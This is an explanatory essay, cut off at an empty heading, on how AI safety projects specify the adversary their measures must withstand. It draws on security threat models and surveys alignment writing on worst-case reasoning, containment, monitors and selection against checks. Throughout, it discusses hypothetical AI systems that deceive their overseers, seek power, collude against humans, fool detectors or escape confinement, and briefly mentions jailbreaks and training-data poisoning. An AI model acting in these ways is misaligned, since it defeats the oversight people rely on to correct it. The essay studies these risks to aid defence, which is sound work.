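# How to specify the adversary an AI safety project is meant to withstand

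## What it means to name an adversary

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can do. Engineers write one before they choose defences, because they cannot build every defence and the right ones depend on the opponent. The same idea applies to AI safety, the field that works to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Researchers in both build protective measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring tools that track what an AI system does, and sealed environments for testing a system before release. Any such measure will stop some opponents and fail against others.

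An adversary is any person, organisation or AI system that a designer assumes is trying to make a safety measure fail. Naming one usually means stating a capability class rather than identifying a particular adversary. The class includes every adversary within certain limits on resources, skill, knowledge, access, time and number. Readers learn little from the claim that a measure "works" unless they know the class.

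### One server, three intruders

Suppose a company keeps its customers' records on its own server. The weakest intruder it has to consider is what security people call a script kiddie, who runs attack programs that other people wrote. He tries common passwords and flaws for which the software's maker has already published a fix. Strong passwords and prompt updates stop most of this. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, recommends 56 basic safeguards to every enterprise against the most common attacks, and ranks them as the cheapest and easiest of its safeguards to put in place. *Visualizing Security Posture by Mapping Tools to the CIS Framework* (2026), a set of CIS slides, lists 16 software tools, some of them free, and ten written policies for doing so. According to the slides, these measures defend against over 70% of the techniques in the top five types of attack,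 though that is CIS's figure for its own list.

A criminal group is more patient and divides its labour. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson describes the trade in *Who Is the Opponent?* (2020), the second chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*: one gang writes the malicious software, another harvests bank credentials, and others turn them into cash. Breaking into one chosen account costs a customer about $750. The more professional ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key, get in quietly and wait until several days or weeks of backups are unreadable too, so last night's backup is no help. The company needs older copies that the server cannot overwrite, a payment procedure that a forged email from the chief executive cannot bypass, and logs detailed enough to show whether an infected machine is one of thousands or the start of an attack on this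 company. Much of the cost of these defences is staff time. CIS adds 74 safeguards for enterprises with several departments and differing risks, and a final 23 for those that must prevent or lessen sophisticated attacks.

An intelligence service can break in by methods that few of these measures prevent. It may hold zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't fix. Anderson describes American agents who intercept routers on their way to foreign buyers, add surveillance implants and repack them under factory seals. He also describes a British operation against Belgium's main telephone company, which began when the attackers picked out three technical employees and took over their computers as they visited sites such as LinkedIn. Against an opponent like this, the company has to worry about its suppliers, its administrators and the room that houses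 its computers, as well as its software. A later chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering* explains that data centres have barriers, sensors and alarms because an attacker can change the software on a computer that doesn't resist physical tampering.

The Pentagon has estimated some of the cost of defending against a named adversary. The third and highest level of its certification scheme for contractors covers information that needs protection against advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded intruders, often working for a state, who get into a network and stay there. This level includes 110 requirements from an older federal standard and 24 from a stricter one (KPMG, 2025). *DoD Releases Cost Projections for CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, from Potomac Officers Club, reports that a large organisation would spend a projected $21.1 million in one-off engineering costs and $4.1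 million in recurring ones. The rule excludes the cost of requirements already imposed by earlier contracts (Federal Register, 2024), so most of that money seems to be for the 24 stricter requirements. The figures are for a large contractor's systems, not a single server. They also can't be directly compared with the estimates for the lower levels, which cover only assessment, certification and affirmation, as DefenseScoop reported.

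A state will use a script kiddie's methods where they still work, so a company that pays for the expensive defences still needs the cheap ones. In 2017 intruders took the personal data of at least 145.5 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, and US prosecutors later indicted four members of the Chinese military for it. According to Anderson, the intruders got in through a flaw for which a fix had been available for two months or, in the version that came out in litigation, through a web portal whose username and password were both "admin".

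Small organisations can reason in the same way without spending anything. The operators of LessWrong, a discussion site that carries a good deal of writing on alignment, did so in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. They thought the most likely attacker was a criminal operation that breaks into many sites at once and uses software to scan the stolen data for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. They thought an attack by someone with a grudge, looking for damaging information about an enemy, was possible but unlikely. They therefore advised users to replace any password or key they had ever left in a draft or private message.

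### Mossad, not-Mossad and the former partner

The best-known short version of this reasoning comes from *This World of Ours*, a humorous column for a computing magazine, in which James Mickens (2014) wrote that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password and some care with suspicious email will probably be enough against not-Mossad, but nothing will work against Mossad, for which the column jokingly suggests magical amulets or moving into a submarine. Mickens was complaining that researchers in his own field were working on remote attacks against pacemakers, which threaten very few people, while everybody else still lacked an easy way to make passwords both strong and memorable.

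That is sound advice on where to put effort, but it is too simple as a description of opponents, as Anderson's chapter shows. One reason is that attackers can reuse each other's tools. In April 2017 a group of leakers published EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency tool for breaking into Windows computers. Within months North Korea had used it in a worm that disrupted British hospitals, and Russia had used it in another, aimed at Ukraine, that also cost the Danish shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk was not the target, so a threat model limited to intelligence services with a reason to attack a shipping line would have missed the attack.

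The other difficulty concerns the weakest opponent on Mickens's chart, a former boyfriend or girlfriend who breaks into an email account. Mickens's remedy is a strong password. Anderson, however, ranks protecting a woman who is leaving an abusive husband among the hardest problems in information security. The husband knows her passwords, can answer every password-recovery question, and may have had her phone long enough to install something on it. His knowledge and access make him a strong adversary, but he has no budget and no special skill, so a ranking by money alone would put him at the bottom.

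Anderson sorts opponents by motive. He lists spies, who act for governments; crooks, who mostly want money; researchers, whom he calls geeks, who look for flaws out of curiosity, for pay or from conscience; and the swamp, his name for the bullies, stalkers and online mobs whose offences are against people. Motive helps a designer predict who will attack and what they will target, but judging how much they can do requires a scale of capability. An early one came from IBM, and Anderson and Kuhn quote it in *Tamper Resistance* (1996). IBM's engineers divided attackers into clever outsiders, who may be very intelligent but know too little about the system; knowledgeable insiders, who have potential access to most of it; and funded organisations, which can hire whole teams of complementary specialists. RAND, an American research institute, has since drawn up five classes with AI companies in mind.

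Anderson holds that a designer must choose which adversaries to withstand, however they are sorted. A single component, such as an encryption method, can resist every reasonable adversary, but a complex system cannot do so and still do useful work at a reasonable cost. He says the engineer should ask what the likely opponents can do, what they want, how certain that assessment is, and how it might change over the system's lifetime.

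### The same phrase for a story about catastrophe

In AI safety, "threat model" has acquired a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Rohin Shah uses the second meaning in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, which he presents as his personal views and not those of the AI laboratory DeepMind. His threat model has two parts. The development model is an account of how people arrive at AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Shah uses loosely for any powerful AI system), and the risk model is an account of how that system then leads to an existential catastrophe.

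Shah's examples show what goes wrong when either the risk model or the development model is missing. In one familiar risk model, an AI system plans to maximise some quantity and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This model points to remedies, such as systems that optimise less hard, but it leaves out how anyone would come to build such a system, so readers cannot use it to judge how likely the danger is. Accounts of AGI growing out of today's language models are plausible development models but leave out what exactly would go wrong. Shah's own candidate combines the two models: a neural network trained on many tasks develops general skills, then the world changes, for instance through a pandemic, and the network adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Even so, he thought the field did not yet have compelling examples.

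A story of this kind can be complete in Shah's sense without specifying how strong the adversary is, which determines whether a given safeguard holds. Shah says that his use of "AGI" is deliberately vague about the level of power. The story may not even contain an adversary, since a system that generalises badly need not be trying to defeat anything. It is still useful for working out why an AI system might become an adversary. From here on, "threat model" has only its security meaning: who the adversary is, what it wants and what it can do.

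### The misuser, the thief and the AI system itself

Discussions of AI risk tend to run together three opponents who stand in different places and want different things.

A person who misuses an AI system has ordinary access to it, often as a paying customer, and wants it to produce something the developer forbids. Developers respond by training the system to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs. How well this works depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, found that such measures reduced accidental harm, but that attackers easily got past the training with jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model ignore its restrictions. A failure that would happen by accident once in a million uses can happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. Qi and colleagues also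 allow for a grey area, since some people give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

A thief wants the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced. In *Harrison D's Shortform*, a policy memo posted on a forum, Harrison D argues that models become more attractive to steal as they grow more capable and more expensive to train. The defences are the same as in the server example, except that they protect weights instead of customer records. Refusal training is meant for a customer with a clever prompt, and neither it nor a locked server room can replace the other. A thief can also go on to misuse the model, because a stolen copy runs without the owner's filters.

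A designer treats the AI system itself as an adversary by assuming that it may work against its operators. Its developers have already given it access so that it can do its work, so it does not need to break in. On IBM's old scale, it is closest to the knowledgeable insider. The relevant defenses are monitoring, limits on what it may access, and containment during testing.

Describing a project only as "AI safety" work does not specify its adversary, even under the usual distinction between safety and security. Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world, and security as preventing harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. By these definitions, theft is a security problem and an AI system that turns on its operators is a safety problem. Misuse is both, because an attacker breaks the system's restrictions and the system then harms someone else.

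### The complaint about alignment research

Where the adversary is the AI system itself, some people in the field think their colleagues have skipped a security engineer's first step, saying who the adversary is. *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer MadHatter, argues that alignment researchers have adopted the security engineer's habit of asking how things could go wrong, but not the habit of specifying whom they are defending against. Defenders have to think about zero-days and the physical safety of their servers if they expect a nation-state, but not if they expect a script kiddie. In MadHatter's experience, the AI safety community thinks mainly about an unbounded adversary, one with no limit on its capabilities.

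Other informal writing on alignment, from August 2022, makes a similar criticism and puts more emphasis on what researchers could lose. It criticizes vagueness as much as exaggeration, because researchers often do not say whether they mean a scaled-up version of current systems or a superintelligence with near-omniscience and unlimited computing power. If they discard every technique that would fail against the superintelligence, they may discard one that would have worked on the systems people actually build.

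Neither text backs its charge with a survey of the field, so both rest on their writers' impressions. Both propose broadly the same remedy, which is to tie each project to a stated class of adversary, but one would describe the classes using teams of historical figures and the other using a ladder of AI designs.

MadHatter expects three benefits. Researchers could do incremental work that adds up to a research programme, which is very hard when every idea has to survive an opponent without limits. They could tell one another more clearly what a piece of work is for. And they would be less likely to burn out when they first take the problem seriously, since a bounded opponent is less painful to think about than a god that reads minds.

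These are informal proposals, a forum post and a blog essay, and neither describes a project that anyone has run this way. *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research* also concedes that there is a good reason for the habit it criticises: AI capabilities probably do not have much of a ceiling, so whatever level of adversary a researcher chooses, a stronger one will eventually arrive.

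## Decide whether a limit on the adversary is justified

A limit on the adversary can be sensible when designing containment for an AI system, even if the same limit would be a mistake when designing the system itself. MadHatter concedes that a stronger adversary will always arrive eventually, which raises the question of why anyone should set a limit. Several alignment researchers have given careful reasons not to, but their reasons apply to different decisions.

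### Designing as if there were no limit

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a thought experiment in which an advanced AI system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the system would then do something catastrophic, the design has a bug, however unlikely the system is ever to have such power. The design passes if the system would stay aligned or fail safely, for instance by pausing to ask its users. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA engineers finding that their code would blow up a rocket's engines whenever four planets lined up. Even if the planets would not next line up for a century, the engineers would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly.

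The test targets safety arguments that rest on a guess about what the system cannot know or do. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI system for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button when they see one. Their plan works only if the gains come slowly enough for a person to react. Yudkowsky would instead have the system detect any ability that nobody has vetted and stop until somebody approves it. He likewise prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because only the first blocks an option nobody foresaw. He counts it as a bug if the system searches for a way around a security measure, even when everyone expects the search to fail.

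Yudkowsky's argument in *Unbounded analysis* for studying unbounded systems first is about how to do theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must contain a hidden person. He also argued, wrongly, that no machine could play chess, because an opponent's next move does not follow from the position as one step of a calculation follows from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation, on a computer too large to exist. Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what kind of work chess requires, though it took another 47 years and several new ideas to build a machine that beat the world champion. Yudkowsky thought alignment researchers were in Poe's position, because nobody could write an aligned AI program even for an impossibly large computer.

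Yudkowsky adds that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less. This is true of chess, where the person solving the problem has the computing power, but not of barriers against an adversary. An adversary with infinite computing power is harder to stop than a real one, so a barrier that fails against the first may still hold against the second. Yudkowsky also warns that assuming infinite computing power lets errors survive longer, because nobody can run the code, and lets a researcher assume away the hard part. For example, someone studying how an AI system could build a successor with the same goals might suppose that the system simulates the successor exactly. That removes the problem only by requiring every successor to be smaller than its builder.

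Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* makes the less extreme demand that a proposal keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's abilities change. A system that is not robust to scaling up might behave well only because its designers added restrictions that make the harmless route to its goal the easiest, and may stop once it is capable enough to get around them. Scaling down can also be dangerous. A system that does whatever it predicts people would approve of may be safe when its predictions are accurate but erratic when they are poor. The third case, relative scale, concerns systems in which one part proposes plans and another checks them for faults. If the proposer improves faster than the checker, it can find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

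Scaling down is easy to overlook when the focus is on adversaries. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes recognizing its importance only recently. A capability class sets an upper limit on how capable the adversary can be, but a safeguard that relies on a competent AI monitor also needs a lower limit on how capable the monitor must be. One reply to Garrabrant suggests that developers can often establish this lower limit by measuring that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail.

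Garrabrant worries about proposals that lack this robustness because he expects large differences in capability to come quickly. But he also says that robustness is very hard to achieve, and that people may have to depend on systems that have little of it and be careful not to push them too far, which amounts to working within a limit.

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* describes the most systematic use of worst-case reasoning. He alternates between proposing a way to train an AI system and looking for a plausible story in which that training produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the method, even if he doubts the story would happen. In his simplest example, people score videos of predicted futures, and the AI system learns to choose plans that score well. The system understands the world better than the people scoring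 its plans, so it finds a plan to quietly gain influence, take over the cameras and show a fiction more attractive than any real future.

He argues that this could be easier than studying what real systems do, because thinking of one failure takes less time than describing a system's behaviour in general, and extreme toy cases are simple to reason about. He adds that a method that survives those cases should work without a forecast of what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25–50% and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns.

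Even Christiano's worst case has limits, which the researcher chooses and writes down. A story has to be consistent with what he knows about the world. He rejected one of his own stories, in which an AI system simulated physics in atomic detail, because a computer cannot run such a simulation of a world that contains the computer. He kept a less extreme version. If every method looks doomed, he is willing to add an assumption that makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it.

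### Six reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) lists six reasons for pessimism and argues that people conflate them. In discussing the post with him, Mary Phuong suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do.

The most familiar reason to assume the worst case is that something is optimising against you. Ten smart people might check an unaligned AI system's proposed actions for hidden traps, but the system would probably find a trap they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions are disastrous, the system is looking for those. Shlegeris says that anyone who rejects the worst-case assumption must show that nobody is selecting for bad actions, that there are none, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. Limiting the adversary's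 capability means making the third claim. If that claim is correct, the designer no longer needs a measure that withstands every possible attack, but must still assume the worst that an adversary within the limit could do.

Things can also go badly without anyone intending it, because most of the available outcomes are bad. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, may produce a treacherous model if most of the models it could reach are treacherous. If half of them were aligned, the chance of a good result would be about half. Limiting an adversary's abilities does not change these proportions.

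Ryan Greenblatt gave a more general reason, which is that people are too optimistic about their plans. A team that regularly finishes late should probably distrust its estimate of what an AI system cannot do. This is a reason to set the limit with a margin, but no choice of limit removes the problem, because the people choosing it are subject to the same optimism.

The other three reasons are about where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in all easier cases. Alignment researchers do the same when they design a form of adversarial training on the assumption that nobody can read a model's internal workings. They expect to have some tools for doing so but want a method that doesn't rely on them. Even if a limit on the adversary is realistic, the researcher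 should give up the more pessimistic assumption only if it turns out to make the problem insoluble.

Another reason is marginal impact. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve in the difference between progress made and the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.01 when success is either 1% or 99% likely, so the same work helps roughly 25 times as much when the odds are even. People who think catastrophe unlikely should therefore concentrate on worlds that are worse than they expect. By the same argument, people who think catastrophe likely may do better to work against a weaker adversary than the one they fear.

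Shlegeris calls his remaining reason Murphyjitsu. For example, a terrorist might become one of the people who label an AI system's training data, and poison the data. That is improbable, but there may be a hundred stories like it. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. Limiting the adversary's capabilities rules out only the stories that need abilities beyond that limit.

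The six reasons in Shlegeris's post differ in what would overturn them, although one reader's review complained that the post mostly lists things to say to a sceptic. Limiting the adversary can answer only the first reason, and it shortens the list in the last.

### What a limit has in its favour

The simplest argument for a limit is that defending against every adversary can require giving up too much. *Extreme Security*, a 2022 forum post, explains that "password" is a bad password because attackers are likely to try it. If no attacker ever would, it would be an excellent choice. Most people do better with a random password, which stays safe even when the attacker knows how they chose it. Some organisations can't make their security so independent of what attackers are likely to do. High-frequency traders, for instance, sometimes leave an exploitable bug in place because fixing it would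 slow them down by a millisecond. They have to know which attackers they face, because they are settling for the least security that will do.

*Extreme Security* describes the opposite habit in conversations about alignment. Someone suggests setting two AI systems to debate each other, and a character called Bob asks what happens if they learn to read each other's code and make a pact against humans. Bob responds to every proposal this way, each time imagining an AI system with exactly the properties needed to defeat it. The post accepts that such systems are possible and that the proposals are risky, but argues that anyone who says a check *will* fail should explain how training would produce the system that defeats it. It also acknowledges that arguments based on how AI will probably turn out are fragile, and that nobody should want to stake the world on them.

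A second argument for a limit is that some tasks are impossible against an unlimited opponent. An attacker with enough computing power can break nearly all everyday encryption by trying every possible key, though a few methods are provably secure even then. No learning algorithm can guarantee good predictions if the data may be as unhelpful as possible. An adversary that can bring about any outcome it chooses cannot, by definition, be stopped, so no barrier can be "secure against an omnipotent AI".

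Physics also rules out an omniscient adversary, although this helps designers less than it might seem. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* from the behaviour of chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it by only ten days. Some uncertainty remains at the atomic scale however good the instruments are, so no intelligence could make certain predictions. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in this way, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely.

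Readers of the post answered that an adversary doesn't need to predict everything. A good pinball player keeps the ball where it can be controlled, and people cope with unpredictable weather by building to withstand it. Another reader imagined an AI system equal to ten trillion unusually able people, each working at a hundred times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but no company could count on containing it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky grants that intelligence has theoretical upper bounds but says they seem very high. The laws of physics therefore justify some limit on the adversary, but not one low enough for a designer to build a defense against it. To justify a lower limit, a designer needs evidence about particular systems.

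*AGI Ruin* also contains the best argument against relying on such evidence alone. Yudkowsky argues that building only weak systems solves nothing, because other people will later build strong ones. He also holds that confinement can work only on relatively weak systems, partly because their human operators are insecure. This is a serious objection to treating a bounded measure as a solution to alignment, but it doesn't show that the measure fails against weak systems, which developers also have to run safely.

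### What the system would do and what the barrier can hold

Much of the disagreement comes from applying the omnipotence test to barriers, which it was not made for. The test is for judging what a system would do if nothing stood in its way, whereas a capability class specifies which adversaries a barrier can stop. Evidence about whether a system wants to escape is not evidence about whether the barrier would hold, or vice versa.

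Yudkowsky wants two lines of defence. The first is a system that stays harmless whatever it learns or becomes able to do. The second is a set of precautions, in case the first fails, against a system with "realistic amounts of power". For example, designers who have built an AI system that does not want to open unapproved channels to the outside world might still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and check that no phone masts are nearby. Yudkowsky calls it reasonable to estimate the system's actual abilities for these extra precautions, but he objects to making that estimate the main reason for believing the system safe.

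Nobody can make an AI system omnipotent to see what it would do, so designers have to infer this from its design or from its behaviour when weaker. *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to distrust the second inference, since some problems may appear only at dangerous levels of ability. The first is also hard, because present-day neural networks have little design to inspect. A developer may therefore have to run systems that it cannot show would pass the test, and safety then depends more on the barrier than Yudkowsky intended.

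*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on the AI developer Anthropic's research blog, proposes about six largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model, including audits of its internal workings, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring after release. When one of them finds a problem, developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. The essay largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. To compensate, it states which systems the plan covers: early ones with roughly the abilities of human experts, and not ones substantially better than humans at reasoning. Its writer expects both the detection and the alignment methods to start failing beyond that level. This estimate could be wrong, but because the essay states it explicitly, readers can dispute it directly.

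Sometimes a designer can build a system to enforce a limit on the adversary instead of only estimating that limit. In a discussion on Arbital, the site that hosted the omnipotence test, one participant doubted that designers need to worry about one part of an AI system becoming vastly more capable than the others. He thought such a gap was unlikely to arise unnoticed and that designers could say fairly precisely how small it had to stay. The reply was that the system should detect the gap and then restrain the stronger part or shut down. If that mechanism works, safety no longer depends on his forecast. But a capable system might fool the detector, so the designer also needs to specify the adversary that the detector must withstand.

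### Selection can defeat a check without an opponent

*Extreme Security* suggests that large GPT-style models would not be hiding their abilities, because gradient descent doesn't work that way. A comment on the post offers a counterargument that doesn't assume a hostile intelligence at any stage. It argues that training a neural network is less like writing a program than like the way the immune system generates many candidates and filters out the bad ones. A filter for misalignment lets through both aligned models and the misaligned models it happens to miss. If those misaligned models are much more common than aligned ones, a developer who keeps generating models until one passes will usually end up with a misaligned model that the filter missed.

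Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 is aligned and always passes, and that the check wrongly passes 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, one aligned model passes, and so do about 100 misaligned ones. Only about 1% of the models that pass are aligned, although the check catches 99% of the bad ones. In general, if *a* is the share of candidates that are aligned and *f* is the share of misaligned ones that pass,

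P(aligned, given a pass) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

In this example, the developer needs a check that misses only one bad model in 10,000 for a model that passes to have an even chance of being aligned. Two checks that each miss 1% of bad models would achieve this, and a third would raise the chance to about 99%, provided that a bad model that passes one check is no more likely than other bad models to pass the next. That may well not be true. If half the candidates were aligned to begin with, though, a single check that misses 1% of bad models would be enough to reach 99%.

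So the force of the objection depends on how rare aligned models are among those that training produces, and nobody has measured that. The commenter thinks they are very rare, because human values are intricate and easy to get slightly wrong, and because most goals would lead a system to resist correction. Anthropic's essay is more hopeful. It reports essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is some evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a misaligned model that passed every test would probably go unrecorded.

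A pass after a long run of failures is less reassuring than a pass on the first attempt. The formula treats them the same because it assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with known values of *a* and *f*. But a long run of failures suggests that aligned models are rarer than the developer hoped. Developers also choose each new attempt in the light of what the checks caught last time, so they may gradually steer towards models that the checks miss. Yudkowsky makes the same point about training directly against a detector of bad thoughts, which partly produces better thoughts and partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that a full set of excellent checks might plausibly survive thousands of rounds of retraining, while two or three checks might fail after a handful. The essay presents these figures as judgements that depend on how likely misalignment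 was in the first place.

A limit on the AI system's intelligence does not remove this problem, because a model can fall into a check's blind spot without understanding the check. The developer can instead limit the search by trying fewer candidates, reusing each check less often, and holding one check back until the end. The limit on the system's abilities becomes useful again once a misaligned model has passed the checks and a barrier has to contain it.

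### When to set a limit

The decision depends on what the project is relying on to keep people safe.

| What the project relies on | What to assume about the adversary |
|---|---|
| A barrier, such as a filter, a sealed test environment or a monitor | Set a limit, backed by evidence and with a margin for optimism |
| The AI system's own goals and design | Set no limit, and treat any step that needs the system to be weak or ignorant as a bug |
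| A theoretical method meant to work for systems nobody has built yet | Start without a limit, and add the mildest assumption that makes the problem soluble if it proves insoluble |
| A check that selects among trained models | Estimate how common aligned models are and how often the check wrongly passes others, and limit the number of attempts |

A developer can reasonably design a barrier against a limited adversary when they have evidence that the adversary is within the limit, have a way to notice if that changes, and could recover from being wrong. If any of these is missing, the developer should give the system less access, add a defence that would fail for different reasons, or not run the system. Assuming an unlimited adversary would not help, because no barrier holds against one.

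A project that gives a capable AI system real access should design the system to behave well however capable it is, and should also build defences against a system with a specified level of ability in case that design fails. For example, a company that lets an AI agent work on the company's software can design the agent to stop and ask whenever it finds a permission that nobody has approved, and reject any design that works only if the agent never finds one. The company can also assume that this design has failed, and build network restrictions and monitoring to withstand an agent with, say, the skill of a strong human programmer and a week to work undetected. If later tests show that the agent is better than that, the company has to rebuild the restrictions or withdraw the access, but the instruction to stop and ask should not need to change.

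## Choose how to describe an AI adversary's strength

A designer who limits the adversary's strength still has to specify the limit. Budgets and headcounts give a rough scale for human intruders. An AI system has no paid staff, so people have instead described its strength by comparison to a team of people with the same abilities, by the type of machine, by the time an expert would need to do equally good work, and by the share of skilled people it outperforms.

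Four questions help in choosing between these descriptions. Are the classes nested, so that a defence that holds against a strong adversary also holds against weaker ones? Can anyone tell which class a real system is in? Can a designer work out from the class which defences will fail? Would a person outside the field understand the description?

### A team of people

In *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research*, MadHatter describes an AI adversary's strength using a reference team, which is a list of people from history. The project assumes the adversary has all the abilities these people would have if they coordinated perfectly and had all modern knowledge.

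MadHatter uses a team with one member, Napoleon, to think about confinement. Napoleon's enemies exiled him to Elba, but he escaped and went back to war. They then sent him to St Helena, where he stayed until he died. MadHatter concludes that people will probably fail at their first attempt to confine an AI system, but may succeed at the second if they survive the first failure and the adversary has not changed. He thinks many people in alignment would say that confinement is impossible and not worth trying.

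Napoleon's two exiles are weak evidence for this. The main difference between them was the prison. On Elba, he ruled the island and kept his own soldiers, a few days' sail from France, whereas St Helena was a remote South Atlantic island with a British garrison. The example supports improving a barrier after it fails. But an AI system that has escaped once may have copied itself or learned from the attempt, and the second barrier would then have to contain a stronger opponent.

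For deception, the team is Harry Houdini and Adolf Hitler. Houdini, a stage magician, used his knowledge of tricks to expose fraudulent mediums for much of his later life. Hitler used convincing lies and threats of violence to get a great many people to do terrible things. MadHatter asks how a small business could safely get a press release from an AI system with both men's abilities, and has no good answer.

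He then drops Hitler and tries an easier problem, in which the system guards a diamond in a vault. The system understands the vault better than its owners do, and they rely on its reports to know whether the diamond is still there. The only remedy MadHatter can imagine is a second Houdini who thinks as fast as the one in charge of the vault and does not collude with him. He admits that many alignment researchers have a low opinion of setting one AI system against another. Still, shrinking the team has produced a specific defence, and a project could try to test its two conditions, equal speed and no collusion.

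Reference teams can be ranked only when one contains the other. With perfect coordination, Houdini and Hitler can do anything that Houdini can do alone, so a safety measure that holds against the pair also holds against him. Houdini and Napoleon can't be sensibly ranked. There is also no test for whether a model matches Houdini, and two researchers may imagine different Hitlers, depending on how much of his power over people they attribute to his party and his police. The historical record is less useful once the team has modern knowledge, because nobody knows how good a hacker Napoleon would have been. An outsider can easily picture "We built this test environment to hold Napoleon", though MadHatter himself calls the framework "slightly weird and at times deeply offensive".

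Other writers describe teams of unnamed people. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, asks readers to picture the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of. The most widely repeated version is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as millions of copies of one model. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and has every tool available to a person working through a computer. The copies think and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately or together. They have no bodies but can operate robots and laboratory equipment.

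The "country of geniuses" description specifies number and speed, which MadHatter's rule leaves out. A project that borrows the phrase would still have to choose its figures, because the essay describes AI systems as hundreds of times faster than people but also allows the country ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Amodei says the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something alien. This isn't a drawback when the phrase is used to define a capability class, since a capability class leaves motives open.

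The "country of geniuses" describes only one level of strength, and few projects could claim that their barriers would withstand it. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. A project that builds barriers is therefore more likely to use the phrase to name an adversary that its claim excludes. Outsiders do pick up the phrase easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained it as machines with Nobel-winning genius in many fields, and Fortune (2026) used it in the opening sentence of a news story.

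### A type of machine

The other informal proposal for tying projects to adversaries is the ladder of AI designs, which has four steps. Each step describes how a system works and what it still can't do.

| Type of system | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods, scaled up | Knows most of what is on the internet and plans a little | Learns mainly by trial and error, copes badly with unfamiliar problems, and can run only simple explicit algorithms |
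| Deep learning with major advances | Finds a useful algorithm in a research paper, writes the code and runs it; improves with more computing time | Estimates probabilities poorly when there are too many possibilities to handle |
| Superintelligence after rapid self-improvement | Has all existing human knowledge, predicts people very accurately, and produces as much science as a civilisation | Needs new data to invent technologies far from present knowledge, and cannot quickly solve the hardest computational problems |
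| Reasoner with unlimited computing power | Searches every possible program for one that defeats the defence | No computational limit |

The last two rows borrow from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoner that no real computer could run in full. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put a similar ideal, Universal AI, at the top of the range of machine intelligence. They set a lower bar for superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people but not necessarily omnipotent.

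The steps are roughly nested, and they are the most useful of the four descriptions for predicting which defences fail. Ordinary encryption should survive every adversary except the one with unlimited computing power. Developers might hide a fact from a scaled-up current system by keeping it out of the training data, but a superintelligence might be able to deduce it. A defence that assumes the system cannot carry out a long, exact calculation fails once the system can write and run code.

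Real systems can be hard to place on the ladder, even though their developers know how they built them, because AI has not developed in the order the ladder sets out. Today's leading models are still neural networks that developers improved largely by scaling, but they also write and run programs and do better with more computing time. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent achievements, an AI run that found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A designer who had labelled such a system "current methods, scaled up" would be relying on limits that no longer apply.

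The type is also a poor guide to skill. A small network and one a thousand times larger may have the same design and belong on the same step. A programmer would understand project wording such as "holds against a neural network that can write and run its own code", but a minister probably would not.

### The time an expert would need

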